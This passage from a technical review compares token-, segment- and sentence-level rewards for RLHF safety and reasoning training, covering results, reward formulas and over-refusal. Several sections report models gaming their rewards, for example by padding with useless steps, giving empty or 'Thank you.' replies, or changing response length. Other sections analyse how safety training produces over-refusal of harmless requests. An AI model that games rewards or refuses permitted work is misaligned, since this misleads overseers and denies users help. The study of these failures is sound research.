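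The rewriter copies most of what it reads. It therefore gives a high probability to tokens worth keeping and a low one to tokens it would replace. If $p_t$ is the probability it gives to token $t$ of the policy's solution, the reward is

$$r_t = \text{clip}\big(p_t - 0.5,\ a,\ b\big)$$

where clip moves any value outside the limits $a$ and $b$ to the nearer limit. The limits are −0.1 and 0 for a wrong solution, and 0 and 0.5 for a right one.

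If a wrong solution contains "3 × 4 = 14" and the rewriter gives "14" a probability of 0.02, the difference from 0.5 is −0.48 and the reward is −0.1. The neighbouring tokens, at 0.95, get 0, so this part of the training does not target them. In a right solution, a token at 0.95 gets +0.45 and a token at 0.3 gets 0. No token can therefore earn a positive reward in a wrong solution or a penalty in a right one.

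RLMEC also has an imitation term, which trains the policy to produce the rewriter's corrected solution from the question alone, with extra weight on the edited tokens. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter model with the method's components removed in turn. The table shows accuracy on commonsense questions (ECQA), science questions (ARC), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and the mathematics part of a general knowledge test (MMLU).

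| Version | ECQA | ARC | GSM8K | MMLU mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 76.1% | 62.5% | 56.6% | 41.3% |
| Full RLMEC | 79.5% | 65.2% | 58.2% | 45.1% |
| Without token-level scores | 78.8% | 64.5% | 58.4% | 44.5% |
| Imitation term only | 77.9% | 64.2% | 58.6% | 43.8% |
| Without the imitation term | 74.3% | 61.3% | 7.4% | 20.1% |

Without imitation, the token rewards left the model worse than before on all four tests and nearly destroyed its arithmetic. With imitation, removing the token-level scores changed accuracy by less than a point in either direction. The full method beat ordinary PPO by an average of 4.0 points across four question-answering tests and 3.5 points across four mathematics tests. But PPO had no corrected solutions to imitate, and supervised training that included the rewriter's solutions closed more than half of the gap on mathematics and a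 little under half on question answering.

The RLMEC abstract lists reducing harmfulness among the purposes of reinforcement learning, but all eight tests concern reasoning, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues leave alignment and hallucination to future work. The method may not transfer easily to harmful outputs, because the rewriter needs a correct solution to work towards. For a harmful request, that solution would often be a refusal, and small edits can't turn a page of dangerous instructions into a refusal. A sequence-to-sequence reward model from later in 2024 also derives token rewards from rewriting, and its developers tested it on safety dialogues.

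### Edited data or token scores?

Two other groups used edits on general preference data, and they disagree about why edits help. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, had Claude 2 lightly improve the less preferred response in each pair of an existing dataset. They then trained a reward model to score the edited version above the original, where a response's score is the average of its token scores. If the two versions are equally long and the unchanged tokens keep their scores, only the edited tokens affect the comparison.

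That condition is hard to meet because each token's score depends on the text before it, so an early edit can shift every later score. Xu and colleagues concede that they have no rigorous proof that the method allocates rewards correctly.

They trained LLaMA 7B and had Claude compare its answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate was 46.5% for ordinary PPO, as reported in an earlier benchmark paper. It rose to 51.2% when the reward model learned from edited pairs but still gave one score per response, and to 51.6% with token scores. Each figure has a margin of 1.8 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the edited data. Token scores added no measurable quality, but with them PPO reached its best performance in half the time.

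Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *TLCR*, found almost the reverse. They showed GPT-4 both responses in a pair and had it revise the rejected one with minimal changes. Tokens that GPT-4 deleted or replaced counted as negative, tokens it put in counted as positive, and the rest were neutral. A classifier learned to estimate the probability $D_t$ that a token is positive, given the text so far, with a target of 0.5 for neutral tokens. The reward is

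$$r_t = 2D_t - 1$$

so a token with a probability of 0.9 earns +0.8, one with 0.5 earns nothing, and one with 0.1 loses 0.8. The table gives the scores of the resulting Llama 2 7B models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10.

| Training | Pairs used for the scorer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | None | 3.90 |
| PPO, one score per response | Edited | 4.21 |
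| PPO, one score per response | Original | 4.68 |
| PPO, token rewards of +1, 0 or −1 | Edited | 4.89 |
| PPO, graded token rewards | Edited | 5.04 |

Here the edited pairs made a whole-response reward worse and helped only with token rewards. Why the two studies disagree is unclear. Shared preferences between editor and judge can't fully explain it, since Claude did both jobs in one study and GPT-4 did both in the other. The studies also used different datasets and editing instructions, and only GPT-4 was shown the preferred response while editing.

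Yoon and colleagues also showed how easily a model can exploit a sum of token rewards. Without negative rewards, the model wrote longer responses, which accumulated more positive rewards, and without positive rewards, it wrote shorter responses, which incurred fewer penalties. Both models drifted far from the starting policy, and their text became less natural. A reward that only penalizes harmful tokens would also favor shorter responses.

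Their training data came from Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, but they report only general quality, with no separate measure of harm. The classifier's 81.4% accuracy on single tokens measures agreement with GPT-4's edits, not with human judgments. Yoon and colleagues criticise RLMEC for using strong regularization to compensate for an inadequate reward model, and the collapse without the imitation term supports this criticism.

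### Is a token too small to judge?

In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, the classifier penalizes the "08" in an incorrect "2008". Yin, Yang and colleagues, in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, doubt that such fine-grained scoring works in general. Language models split text into pieces such as "Brit", "cod" and "redd", whose contribution depends on what comes next, but a left-to-right reward model scores each piece without access to the text after it.

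In principle, a token can be scored without seeing the rest of the response, because its credit depends only on the text so far. In practice, this is difficult because the scorer has to learn the expected score for very many partial responses, usually from labels on whole responses.

Yin and colleagues start a new segment wherever the model's uncertainty (entropy) about the next token exceeds a cutoff, normally 1.75. This tends to happen at the start of a phrase. A lower cutoff of 1.5 produced smaller segments and a weaker policy.

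Their reward model learns from ordinary preferences between whole responses, and it scores a response by averaging the scores of its segments. No one labels individual segments, so the model infers their scores from the whole-response judgments. During PPO, each segment's reward is split evenly among its tokens. The table shows win rates on two general benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 (adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard.

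| Starting model | Benchmark | Whole response | Sentence | Token | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | AlpacaEval | 27.1% | 25.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% |
| Phi-3-mini | Arena-Hard | 31.3% | 32.8% | 27.2% | 34.0% |
| Phi-3.1-mini | AlpacaEval | 19.4% | not tested | 22.5% | 26.2% |
| Phi-3.1-mini | Arena-Hard | 19.5% | not tested | 23.2% | 28.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval | 21.2% | not tested | 23.8% | 25.1% |
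| Llama 3 8B | Arena-Hard | 18.7% | not tested | 26.0% | 30.4% |

Segment-level rewards performed best in every comparison. Token-level rewards clearly beat whole-response rewards on two of the three models, so the results show only that segment-level rewards did better, not that token-level rewards fail. The "sentence" version also split text at commas and colons, so its units were closer to clauses.

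The choice of unit mattered less than how the rewards were rescaled. PPO implementations usually rescale rewards by their mean and standard deviation, but the typical score of a segment depends on its position in the response. Yin and colleagues therefore fitted a separate mean and standard deviation for each relative position. Without this correction, the segment method's AlpacaEval win rate on Phi-3-mini fell from 31.1% to between 17% and 20%, below the 27.1% for a whole-response reward.

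Yin and colleagues did not test safety. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, did so for the reward model, though not for the policy. They score each sentence by how much it changes the reward model's output, then combine the sentence scores in a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i \big( r(x, c_1,\dots,c_i) - r(x, c_1,\dots,c_{i-1}) \big)$$

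Here $c_i$ is the $i$-th sentence. If the weights were equal, the intermediate terms would cancel, leaving an ordinary whole-response model, so the weights have to differ. Qiu and colleagues learn them with an attention mechanism, and they again train the whole model on preferences between complete responses.

They tested how often each reward model preferred the better of two responses on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models:

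| RewardBench category | Whole response | Token | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 77.0% | 70.7% | 77.2% |
| Reasoning | 81.8% | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| Average of all four categories | 78.0% | 76.4% | 80.7% |

The sentence model's advantage was mostly on reasoning. On safety, it matched the whole-response model, and the token model scored more than six points lower. Many of the safety pairs compared a refusal with a compliant answer, a difference that concerns the whole response, so scoring individual sentences may have added little.

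### The same scorer at two granularities

Both groups also came closer to isolating granularity by keeping the same scorer and changing only how its scores reached the policy. Qiu and colleagues trained one policy on their model's sentence rewards and another on the same model's combined score. The first won 55.8% of comparisons, or 53.4% after adjustment for length. Yin and colleagues found a larger gap on Phi-3-mini, where the AlpacaEval win rate was 31.1% with separate segment rewards and 27.2% with the segment model's single average. Their comparison isolates granularity less well, because PPO maximizes the sum of the segment rewards, which can favour different responses from their average.

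The opposite combination, using a scorer trained on whole responses to score their parts, worked poorly. On Phi-3-mini it cut the AlpacaEval win rate to 14.4%, below the untrained model's 18.9%. In Qiu and colleagues' version, the resulting policy lost to one trained with a sentence-level reward model in 76.5% of comparisons, or 59.5% after adjusting for length. These results agree with Nikulkov's finding that ordinary reward models judge half-finished responses barely better than chance. They are harder to reconcile with RED, which reported gains from the same kind of scores, though it applied them to tokens.

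### From sentences down to tokens

The most direct attack on token-level credit came in July 2026. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that a preference between whole responses is too noisy to support a separate reward for every token, and that finer splitting amplifies the noise. People judge claims, refusals and instructions, which usually take up a sentence or so. Their method divides one whole-response score in two stages and adds no new judgment:

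1. It replaces each sentence with several variants and records how the reward model's score changes. A formula from bargaining theory turns the estimated influences into shares of the total.
2. A small network, which learns alongside the policy, divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within fixed limits.

In practice, the second stage multiplies the response's advantage $A$ by a bounded factor for each token:

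$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\text{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big]$$

where $w_t$ is the token's weight, $\bar w$ is the average weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If $\lambda$ were 0.5 and the clipping limits were 0.5 and 2, every token would get between 0.75 and 1.5 times the advantage of the response.

These factors are positive, so each token's credit has the same sign as the reward for the whole response. If a harmful answer contains one sentence that warns the reader off, training still lowers that sentence's probability, though perhaps by less. Scoring each sentence separately could reward the warning and penalize the rest.

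The evidence on stability is mixed. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, the average KL divergence from the reference model late in training was 0.0052 with whole-response credit, 0.0062 with sentence-only credit, 0.0090 with token-only credit and 0.0084 with two-stage credit, so the two-stage method drifted nearly as far as the token-only one. The training objective also varied less from step to step with token-only credit than with the whole-response reward, although the spread in these measurements was larger than the differences. They rely more on runs with higher learning rates, where token-only credit drifted fastest. In one such run, the rewards of two earlier token-level methods fell below zero and stayed there for much of the training.

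Sentence-only credit did not clearly beat token-only credit on quality either. In GPT-4o-mini's comparisons, the two-stage method won 54.5% to 35.4% against sentence-only credit and 48.6% to 41.6% against token-only credit, which suggests that token-only credit was the better of the two. A separate reward model ranked sentence-only credit higher.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues also tested their policy on four sets of toxicity and safety prompts. They compared it with whole-response PPO, the attention-based method from Chan and colleagues, which gives each token a share of the reward, and SCAR, which bases each token's share on its average contribution across combinations of tokens. Each cell shows how often the two-stage method won and lost.

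| Prompts | Against whole-response PPO | Against attention shares | Against SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 48.4%–45.4% | 46.9%–48.9% | 51.6%–44.4% |
| ToxiGen | 46.6%–43.4% | 42.4%–46.4% | 47.7%–47.5% |
| AdvBench | 52.5%–43.4% | 52.5%–41.4% | 44.4%–49.6% |
| SafeRLHF | 53.5%–45.3% | 48.7%–48.1% | 50.1%–45.9% |

The judge was a reward model that compared pairs of responses, so these figures show its preferences rather than rates of harmful output, and a response can win because it is better written. The two-stage method beat whole-response PPO on all four sets, by 3 to 9 points, but it lost to attention shares on both toxicity sets and to SCAR on AdvBench. Both of those methods assign credit directly to tokens, the practice that Chen, Zhu and colleagues set out to replace.

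## Accuracy, resolution and cost of the reward

A more precise reward sounds like an improvement, but "precise" can refer to three different properties:

- Granularity is the size of the unit that gets its own score, from a whole response down to a token.
- Resolution is the number of values a score can take. A pass/fail verdict has two, and a probability has a great many.
- Accuracy is how often the score agrees with what the designers wanted judged.

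A reward's granularity, resolution and accuracy can each change without the others. Suppose a model answers a question about stage lighting with "Kill the lights before the curtain rises". A token scorer that gives "Kill" a harm probability of 0.973 has fine granularity and high resolution, but it is wrong. A careful reader who marks a page of bomb-making instructions "harmful" is right, even though the page gets only one score with two possible values.

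### Why a part can be harder to judge than the whole

Ordinary reward models judge the opening words of a response poorly because, as Zhang (2025) points out in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, unfinished responses lie outside their training data. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), which describes a guard model that gives every token of a response a probability of harm, includes the example "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". These words can lead to a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure.

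Harm can also come from a combination of harmless parts. One sentence might give the street where a woman lives, another the time she leaves for work, and a third the fact that she lives alone. Each could appear in an acceptable answer, but together they help a stalker. A scorer that reads each sentence in isolation passes all three. One that also reads the earlier text can catch the combination, but it puts the whole penalty on the third sentence only because it came last.

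Training the scorer on partial text helps. Li and colleagues found that a classifier trained on complete responses did clearly worse on partial ones, while their own monitor, trained on partial text, did not. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen on their own test set. It had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 95.3% on complete responses, but when it read safe responses sentence by sentence, it flagged 45.4% of them at some point.

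Yu and colleagues conclude that tokens carry too little meaning to judge and that sentences are the right unit, but their figures support this only weakly. Across five test sets, the guard built for complete responses flagged an average of 18.5% of safe responses at some point, compared with 7.4% for their sentence-level guard and 9.3% for a token-level version of Qwen3Guard. Training on partial text seems to matter more here than whether the guard judges tokens or sentences.

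Finding the harmful words is still harder than recognising a harmful response. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) tests small probes attached to many language models. At best, the probes ranked an unsafe response above a safe one about 99% of the time, and an unsafe token above a safe one about 95% of the time. In *Run One, Get Two* (2026), a token-level detector called ToRA caught 83.6% of unsafe responses at a 5% false-alarm rate, typically five tokens after the unsafe text began. This delay hardly matters for a guard that only has to stop the response, but in training, a penalty on the token where the score jumps would fall on the wrong words.

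A scorer can even do well on a benchmark without using the response. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, 97.8% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so the guard could learn to judge the prompt instead. Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and it got only 13.9% of the pairs right. As a reward, such a guard would give all the responses in a GRPO group nearly the same score, and GRPO would magnify the small differences that remained. Lenin and colleagues retrained the guard on 106,043 further responses. About half were safe, and about half of the unsafe ones turned harmful only partway through. Averaging the old and new weights raised the guard's mean F1 score on six benchmarks from 72.8% to 83.6%.

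### Four false alarms in a harmless answer

Suppose a token scorer wrongly marks 2% of harmless tokens as harmful, and each mark subtracts one point from the reward. A harmless 200-token answer then loses four points on average, and the chance that it loses none is below 2%.

The effect of these false marks on training depends on which tokens they fall on. If they fall at random, no particular word is singled out, but each harmless token lowers the total reward by an average of 0.02 points. The 200-token answer then loses 4 points and a 20-token refusal loses 0.4, so training on the total reward favours the refusal.

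In practice, false alarms tend to follow particular words. Lenin and colleagues found that guards flagged "crack" in a pastry recipe, "coke" meaning the drink and "shoot" in photography. Because these errors hit the same words every time, they don't cancel out, and further training strengthens the model's tendency to avoid those words. The model may also learn to decline questions that it cannot answer without them.

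False marks can also far outnumber correct ones. Suppose one answer in 20 is harmful because of six of its tokens, and the scorer catches all six but also wrongly marks 2% of harmless tokens. Over 20 answers of 200 tokens each, the scorer makes six correct marks and about 80 false ones.

A whole-response judge with the same error rate wrongly penalizes just as many tokens. It fails one harmless answer in 50 and penalizes all 200 of its tokens, which again averages four per answer. If this judge also tends to fail answers that contain "shoot", the model still learns to avoid the word, but the signal is noisier because the penalty covers every other word in the answer. Finer-grained rewards help the model learn more efficiently, but they also make it learn the scorer's mistakes more efficiently. Human labels would not remove the problem, since annotators seldom agree on where a faulty span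 begins and ends.

### A probability against a pass/fail verdict

An experiment has to keep the judge and the granularity fixed to isolate the effect of resolution. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) did this with Jev, a commercial judge that takes a prompt and a response and returns the probability that the response is harmful. In one version, the reward on harmful prompts was one minus that probability. In the other, it was 1 if the probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On all other prompts, both versions used one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal.

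They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. They ran each version twice with different random seeds but tested the pass/fail reward only on Llama. The table gives the results of both runs at the last step. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, in which another language model compared each trained model's responses to 805 ordinary instructions with those of the original model.

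| Model | Reward | Harmful behaviours shown (HarmBench) | Safe prompts refused (OR-Bench-Hard) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None (original model) | 28.7% | 28.7% | 50% |
| Llama | Pass/fail | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Llama | Probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama | Probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
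| Qwen | None (original model) | 24.0% | 17.9% | 50% |
| Qwen | Probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen | Probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

On Llama, using the harm probability as the reward gave a lower HarmBench rate than the pass/fail reward at all three checkpoints of both runs, although the gap was only 1.4 points by the end of the second run. One reason is that pass/fail scores often tie. If eight responses have harm probabilities between 0.02 and 0.40, they all pass and the model learns nothing from them, but the probabilities still rank them. With the pass/fail reward, the model learned nothing from 92% of the groups of responses to harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% with the probability reward.

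Lee and colleagues add that the remaining pass/fail groups gave too strong a signal, because their scores had a standard deviation of about 0.41, compared with 0.06 for the probability scores. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should remove most of that difference. The same division gives a group with probabilities from 0.010 to 0.012 advantages nearly as large as those of a group with probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, so a high-resolution reward can train the model on noise in the judge's third decimal place.

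Training with the pass/fail reward also led to more harmful responses that Jev missed. Lee and colleagues used a second judge, Qwen3Guard, to check the responses to harmful prompts. Between the first 50 steps and the second half of training, the share that Qwen3Guard flagged as harmful but Jev confidently passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. With the probability as the reward, it fell from 1.5% to 0.5% and from 1.7% to 1.3%. The true shares are probably much lower, because human annotators judged only 13% of such responses from two other probability runs to be harmful.

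The advantage of a probability over pass/fail verdicts may depend on the judge. When GPT-4o mini gave the pass/fail verdicts, Llama finished at 6.0% and 7.7% on HarmBench, far better than with Jev's pass/fail verdicts and about as good as with Jev's probability. Training was unstable, though, and one of those runs was at 73% after 100 steps. Lee and colleagues did not test scores with three or five levels, which would show how much resolution is enough. Training against false statements also involves a choice between binary and graded rewards.

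Higher resolution cannot correct the reward when the judge is confidently wrong. If Jev gives a harmful response a 0.03 probability of being harmful, the response earns a reward of 0.97, almost as much as a harmless one. Before training, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful. A stronger judge may not help much either. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed during training. The two human annotators also often disagreed, so part of the problem is that the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

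The loss on AlpacaEval was about the same with either form of the reward, so resolution doesn't explain it. On ordinary prompts, the reward measured only whether the model had refused, so a poor answer scored as well as a good one. Lee and colleagues then had Jev rate how well each response to these prompts met the request, from 0 to 4, and added a quarter of the expected rating to the reward. Llama went from losing most comparisons with the original model to winning most of them, and Qwen recovered most of its loss. Adding the rating also lowered Llama's HarmBench rate further. Refusals of safe prompts remained erratic on both models.

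### Adding up the scores of the parts

A single score for the whole response gives the model few ways to exploit the reward. Yang and colleagues make this point about sparse rewards in general and warn that every extra reward component adds another way to exploit it. If training adds up the scores of a response's parts, the model can exploit the reward most simply by writing more parts.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. They rewarded correct final answers and added a process reward model's score for each step. The model learned to write large numbers of short, useless steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Later steps were little more than a word or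 an emoji but still scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the total came to 146.

Gao and colleagues propose two fixes. One subtracts a threshold from every step score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a step scored 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.12 gets −0.78, so extra steps can no longer raise the total reward. The other rewards the difference between neighbouring step scores, so most terms cancel in the sum. A safety reward that gives credit for every harmless sentence needs a similar fix.

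Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with a minimum. In their method, PURE, the credit for step $t$ of an $n$-step response is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the position of the worst step. Take four steps, of which the third is wrong:

| Step | Score | Credit with a sum | Credit with PURE |
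|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.9 | +1.2 | −0.8 |
| 2 | +0.9 | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

Summing the step rewards encourages the first two steps even though the solution fails. In the experiments, the model learned to write promising introductions without ever solving the problem. If the minimum is used instead, adding steps that score +0.9 doesn't increase the credit, because the worst step still determines it. The minimum also suits cases where a single dangerous sentence makes the whole response harmful.

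On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the sum of the step scores as the reward collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum raised accuracy to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from checking final answers alone. Around step 270, however, the model began to exploit this reward as well, with replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the step scorer, which uses only the text up to each step and so gives a pleasantry a high score even when nothing follows it. Using the minimum does not prevent this, because adding a step can lower the minimum but never raise it. Also checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised accuracy to 53.3%.

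In safety training, the shortest response without a bad sentence is usually a refusal, so using the lowest sentence score as the reward would require a separate reward for helpfulness. Using the lowest score also makes false alarms more harmful, because one wrongly failed sentence sets the score for the whole answer. If a scorer wrongly fails 2% of harmless sentences, independently of one another, a harmless answer of 20 sentences has a 33% chance of containing at least one failed sentence.

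### The cost of scoring the parts

A developer can estimate the value of an unfinished response by having the model complete it several times and scoring the results. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute this takes. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each cut. The value at each cut was the share of its continuations that reached the right answer, and each segment's reward was the change in value from its start to its end. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO, which gives each solution a single score.

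The continuations made up 91% of all the text the model generated. The same number of generated tokens is enough for 584 updates with ordinary GRPO but only 50 with the segment reward.

| What both methods had in equal amounts | Accuracy with segment rewards, relative to ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|
| Updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

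The gap is smaller at equal training time than at equal tokens because the model generates the continuations in large batches and never trains on them. Using one continuation instead of four narrowed the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time, but ordinary GRPO still did better. The segment reward's lead per update was also unreliable. In separate runs with a higher learning rate and the same number of updates for both methods, a lightly weighted segment reward made no clear difference, and a heavily weighted one lowered the score by 12.4 points.

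These main figures come from one small model, and none of the experiments involved safety. However, Singh and colleagues found a similar loss of 8 to 10 points on three other Qwen models, with up to 4 billion parameters, when token counts were equal. Sampling might work less well for harm, because a fallible judge would have to score each continuation, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer. The judging could be affordable. Lee and colleagues paid at most $2.20 to judge 76,800 responses, so also judging 20 continuations of each would raise the total to about $46, though generating the continuations would cost far more.

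The result does not cover part scores that need no continuations. Singh and colleagues tested one of these, a simple regression that predicts the final score from the model's internal state. It roughly tied with ordinary GRPO at equal tokens and fell about a point behind at equal time. They did not test a separately trained reward model for steps. They also did not test redistribution through attention weights or prefix scores, which takes little more compute than scoring the whole response. A token-level guard also takes little compute. HaloGuard 2.0 scores every token in one pass and, when monitoring 64 responses at once, takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response.

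SCAR avoids continuations but still takes a lot of compute, because it has to run the reward model on many altered versions of the response to compare combinations of parts. Even with the approximation that Zhang describes, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of parts, so scoring 200 tokens separately takes about 100 times as many runs as scoring 20 sentences.

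## Over-refusal and what causes it

Training a model to avoid harmful outputs often makes it refuse harmless requests as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, describe a model that had learned from sample answers how to reason about written safety rules. When asked "How do I beat my wife in checkers?", it refused on the grounds that helping might count as harassment.

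One explanation for such refusals blames the whole-response reward:

1. A whole-response safety score fails an answer because of a single unsafe sentence.
2. Training then lowers the probability of everything in that answer, including the useful sentences and the opening words that committed the model to helping.
3. A refusal contains almost nothing that a safety judge could object to, so training rarely penalizes it.
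4. Refusals of different requests start with the same few words, so a habit of refusing spreads easily to requests that look similar.

According to this explanation, a model learns to refuse when it only needed to drop one sentence. If that is right, sentence-level or token-level rewards should reduce over-refusal.

### Two refusals and two answers

Suppose someone asks how locksmiths open a door when the owner has lost the key. The request is harmless, but a burglar might ask the same thing. GRPO samples two refusals, one safe and helpful answer, and one helpful answer that includes a sentence on getting into a neighbour's house unnoticed. The judge scores these four responses only on safety.

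| Response | Safety score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | +0.58 |
| Refusal | 1 | +0.58 |
| Safe, helpful answer | 1 | +0.58 |
| Helpful answer with an unsafe sentence | 0 | −1.73 |

A refusal gets the same score as a safe, helpful answer, and every sentence in the last answer gets −1.73, including the good ones. Overall, the opening words of the helpful answers score worse than those of the refusals. The openings of the two refusals get +1.15 in total, while those of the two helpful answers get +0.58 and −1.73, or −1.15 in total. Training therefore makes the model more likely to refuse, even though one of its two attempts to help was faultless.

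Rewarding sentences or tokens separately would avoid penalizing the good sentences in a failed response, but it would not change the average update to the opening words, where the model begins to help or refuse. Half of the attempts to help fail and none of the refusals do, so refusing scores higher on average under this reward, even if token-level credit for the same score is assigned perfectly.

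A simple model shows where this leads over a whole training run. Let $a$ be the probability that the model helps and $q$ the probability that its help includes the unsafe sentence. The average safety score is

$$1 - aq$$

The formula is symmetric in $a$ and $q$. If both start at 50% and a separate weight controls each, training lowers them together. When harmful outputs have fallen from 25% to 1%, the model answers only 10% of the time, and 10% of its answers still contain the unsafe sentence. This happens even with exact credit and no noise.

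Finer-grained rewards can prevent over-refusal if each penalty affects only the words that caused it. The model then still helps 50% of the time, and the unsafe sentence appears in 2% of its answers. But this requires an algorithm that ignores later penalties when it updates earlier words. PPO normally includes those penalties, unless it heavily discounts later rewards.

The granularity argument is stronger as a claim about learning speed. A model that receives a single score per answer may learn to refuse well before it learns to leave out unsafe sentences, because a refusal takes the same few words every time, while unsafe sentences differ from answer to answer and the score doesn't show where they are. Once the model refuses, it also has fewer chances to learn to leave those sentences out. Finer rewards could help it learn this faster.

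### Token scores from a rewritten response

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*. Their reward model writes text instead of giving a number. They trained it on pairs of responses from a set of safety dialogues, with the loss

$$L = -\log P(y_w \mid x, y_l) - \log P(y_w \mid x, y_w)$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. The first term teaches the model to turn a rejected response into the preferred one, and the second teaches it to leave a preferred response as it is.

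To score a new response, they compare it with the reward model's rewritten version:

- Tokens before the first difference get +1 each.
- From the first difference on, the reward model reads the policy's own text so far and predicts the next token. The policy's token gets −1 if it differs from the prediction and 0 if it matches.

In the paper's example, a response to a question about making bombs begins with "Making bombs is unsafe." The reward model would have generated the same words, so each of these tokens gets a reward of +1. Once the response departs from the reward model's preferred sequence, later tokens get no reward, even if they match.

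Zhou and colleagues trained one policy on these token scores and another on their sum, given as one score. A response receives the same total either way, so the two policies share a training objective and differ only in the granularity of the reward. A third policy used an ordinary reward model. In the table, utility is the score from a separate reward model for helpfulness, and the safety win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's response to the starting model's.

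| Reward | Gemma 2B utility | Gemma 2B safety win rate | Llama 2 7B utility | Llama 2 7B safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −3.45 | 0.50 | −2.65 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary whole-response score | −9.57 | 0.59 | −12.23 | 0.60 |
| Token scores, summed | −9.16 | 0.71 | −8.22 | 0.64 |
| Token scores, separate | −4.14 | 0.88 | −4.03 | 0.81 |

Ordinary PPO made both models more prone to stock refusals. On Llama, replacing the scorer while keeping a single score recovered 4.0 points of utility, and scoring tokens separately recovered another 4.2. On Gemma, nearly all of the recovery came from scoring tokens separately. Safety improved too, so the models didn't regain utility by becoming less cautious about harm.

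This is evidence for granularity, but it has several weaknesses. The experiment measured utility, not how often the models over-refused. Its prompts came from safety dialogues, where a proper refusal can also lower a helpfulness score, and it included no set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as XSTest. On MT-Bench, the two Llama policies were almost level, at 5.49 with summed scores and 5.51 with separate ones. The models are now old, and other models produced all the ratings.

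The spreads are also wide. Utility scores on Llama varied by 2.9 points around their average with summed scores and by 2.7 with separate ones, while the two averages differed by 4.2. The spreads given for the win rates equal $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate. This is the variance of a single comparison, so it doesn't indicate how much a second training run would differ. Zhou and colleagues repeated the evaluation but describe no repeated training.

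One of their own tests suggests that finer-grained rewards alone are not enough to prevent over-refusal. When they kept only the negative token scores, Gemma gave an empty response 68.5% of the time and Llama did so 86% of the time. An empty response avoids every penalty, no matter how precisely the penalties are assigned.

### Making refusals score less

The rival explanation is that the reward has no term for helpfulness. Multiply each safety score in the locksmith example by a helpfulness score of 0 for a refusal and 1 for a helpful answer, and the advantages change:

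| Response | Safety × helpfulness | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −0.58 |
| Refusal | 0 | −0.58 |
| Safe, helpful answer | 1 | +1.73 |
| Helpful answer with an unsafe sentence | 0 | −0.58 |

The opening words of the helpful answers now get a total of +1.15 and those of the refusals get −1.15, the reverse of before. Each response still has one score. The good sentences in the last answer are still penalized undeservedly, but a third as much as before.

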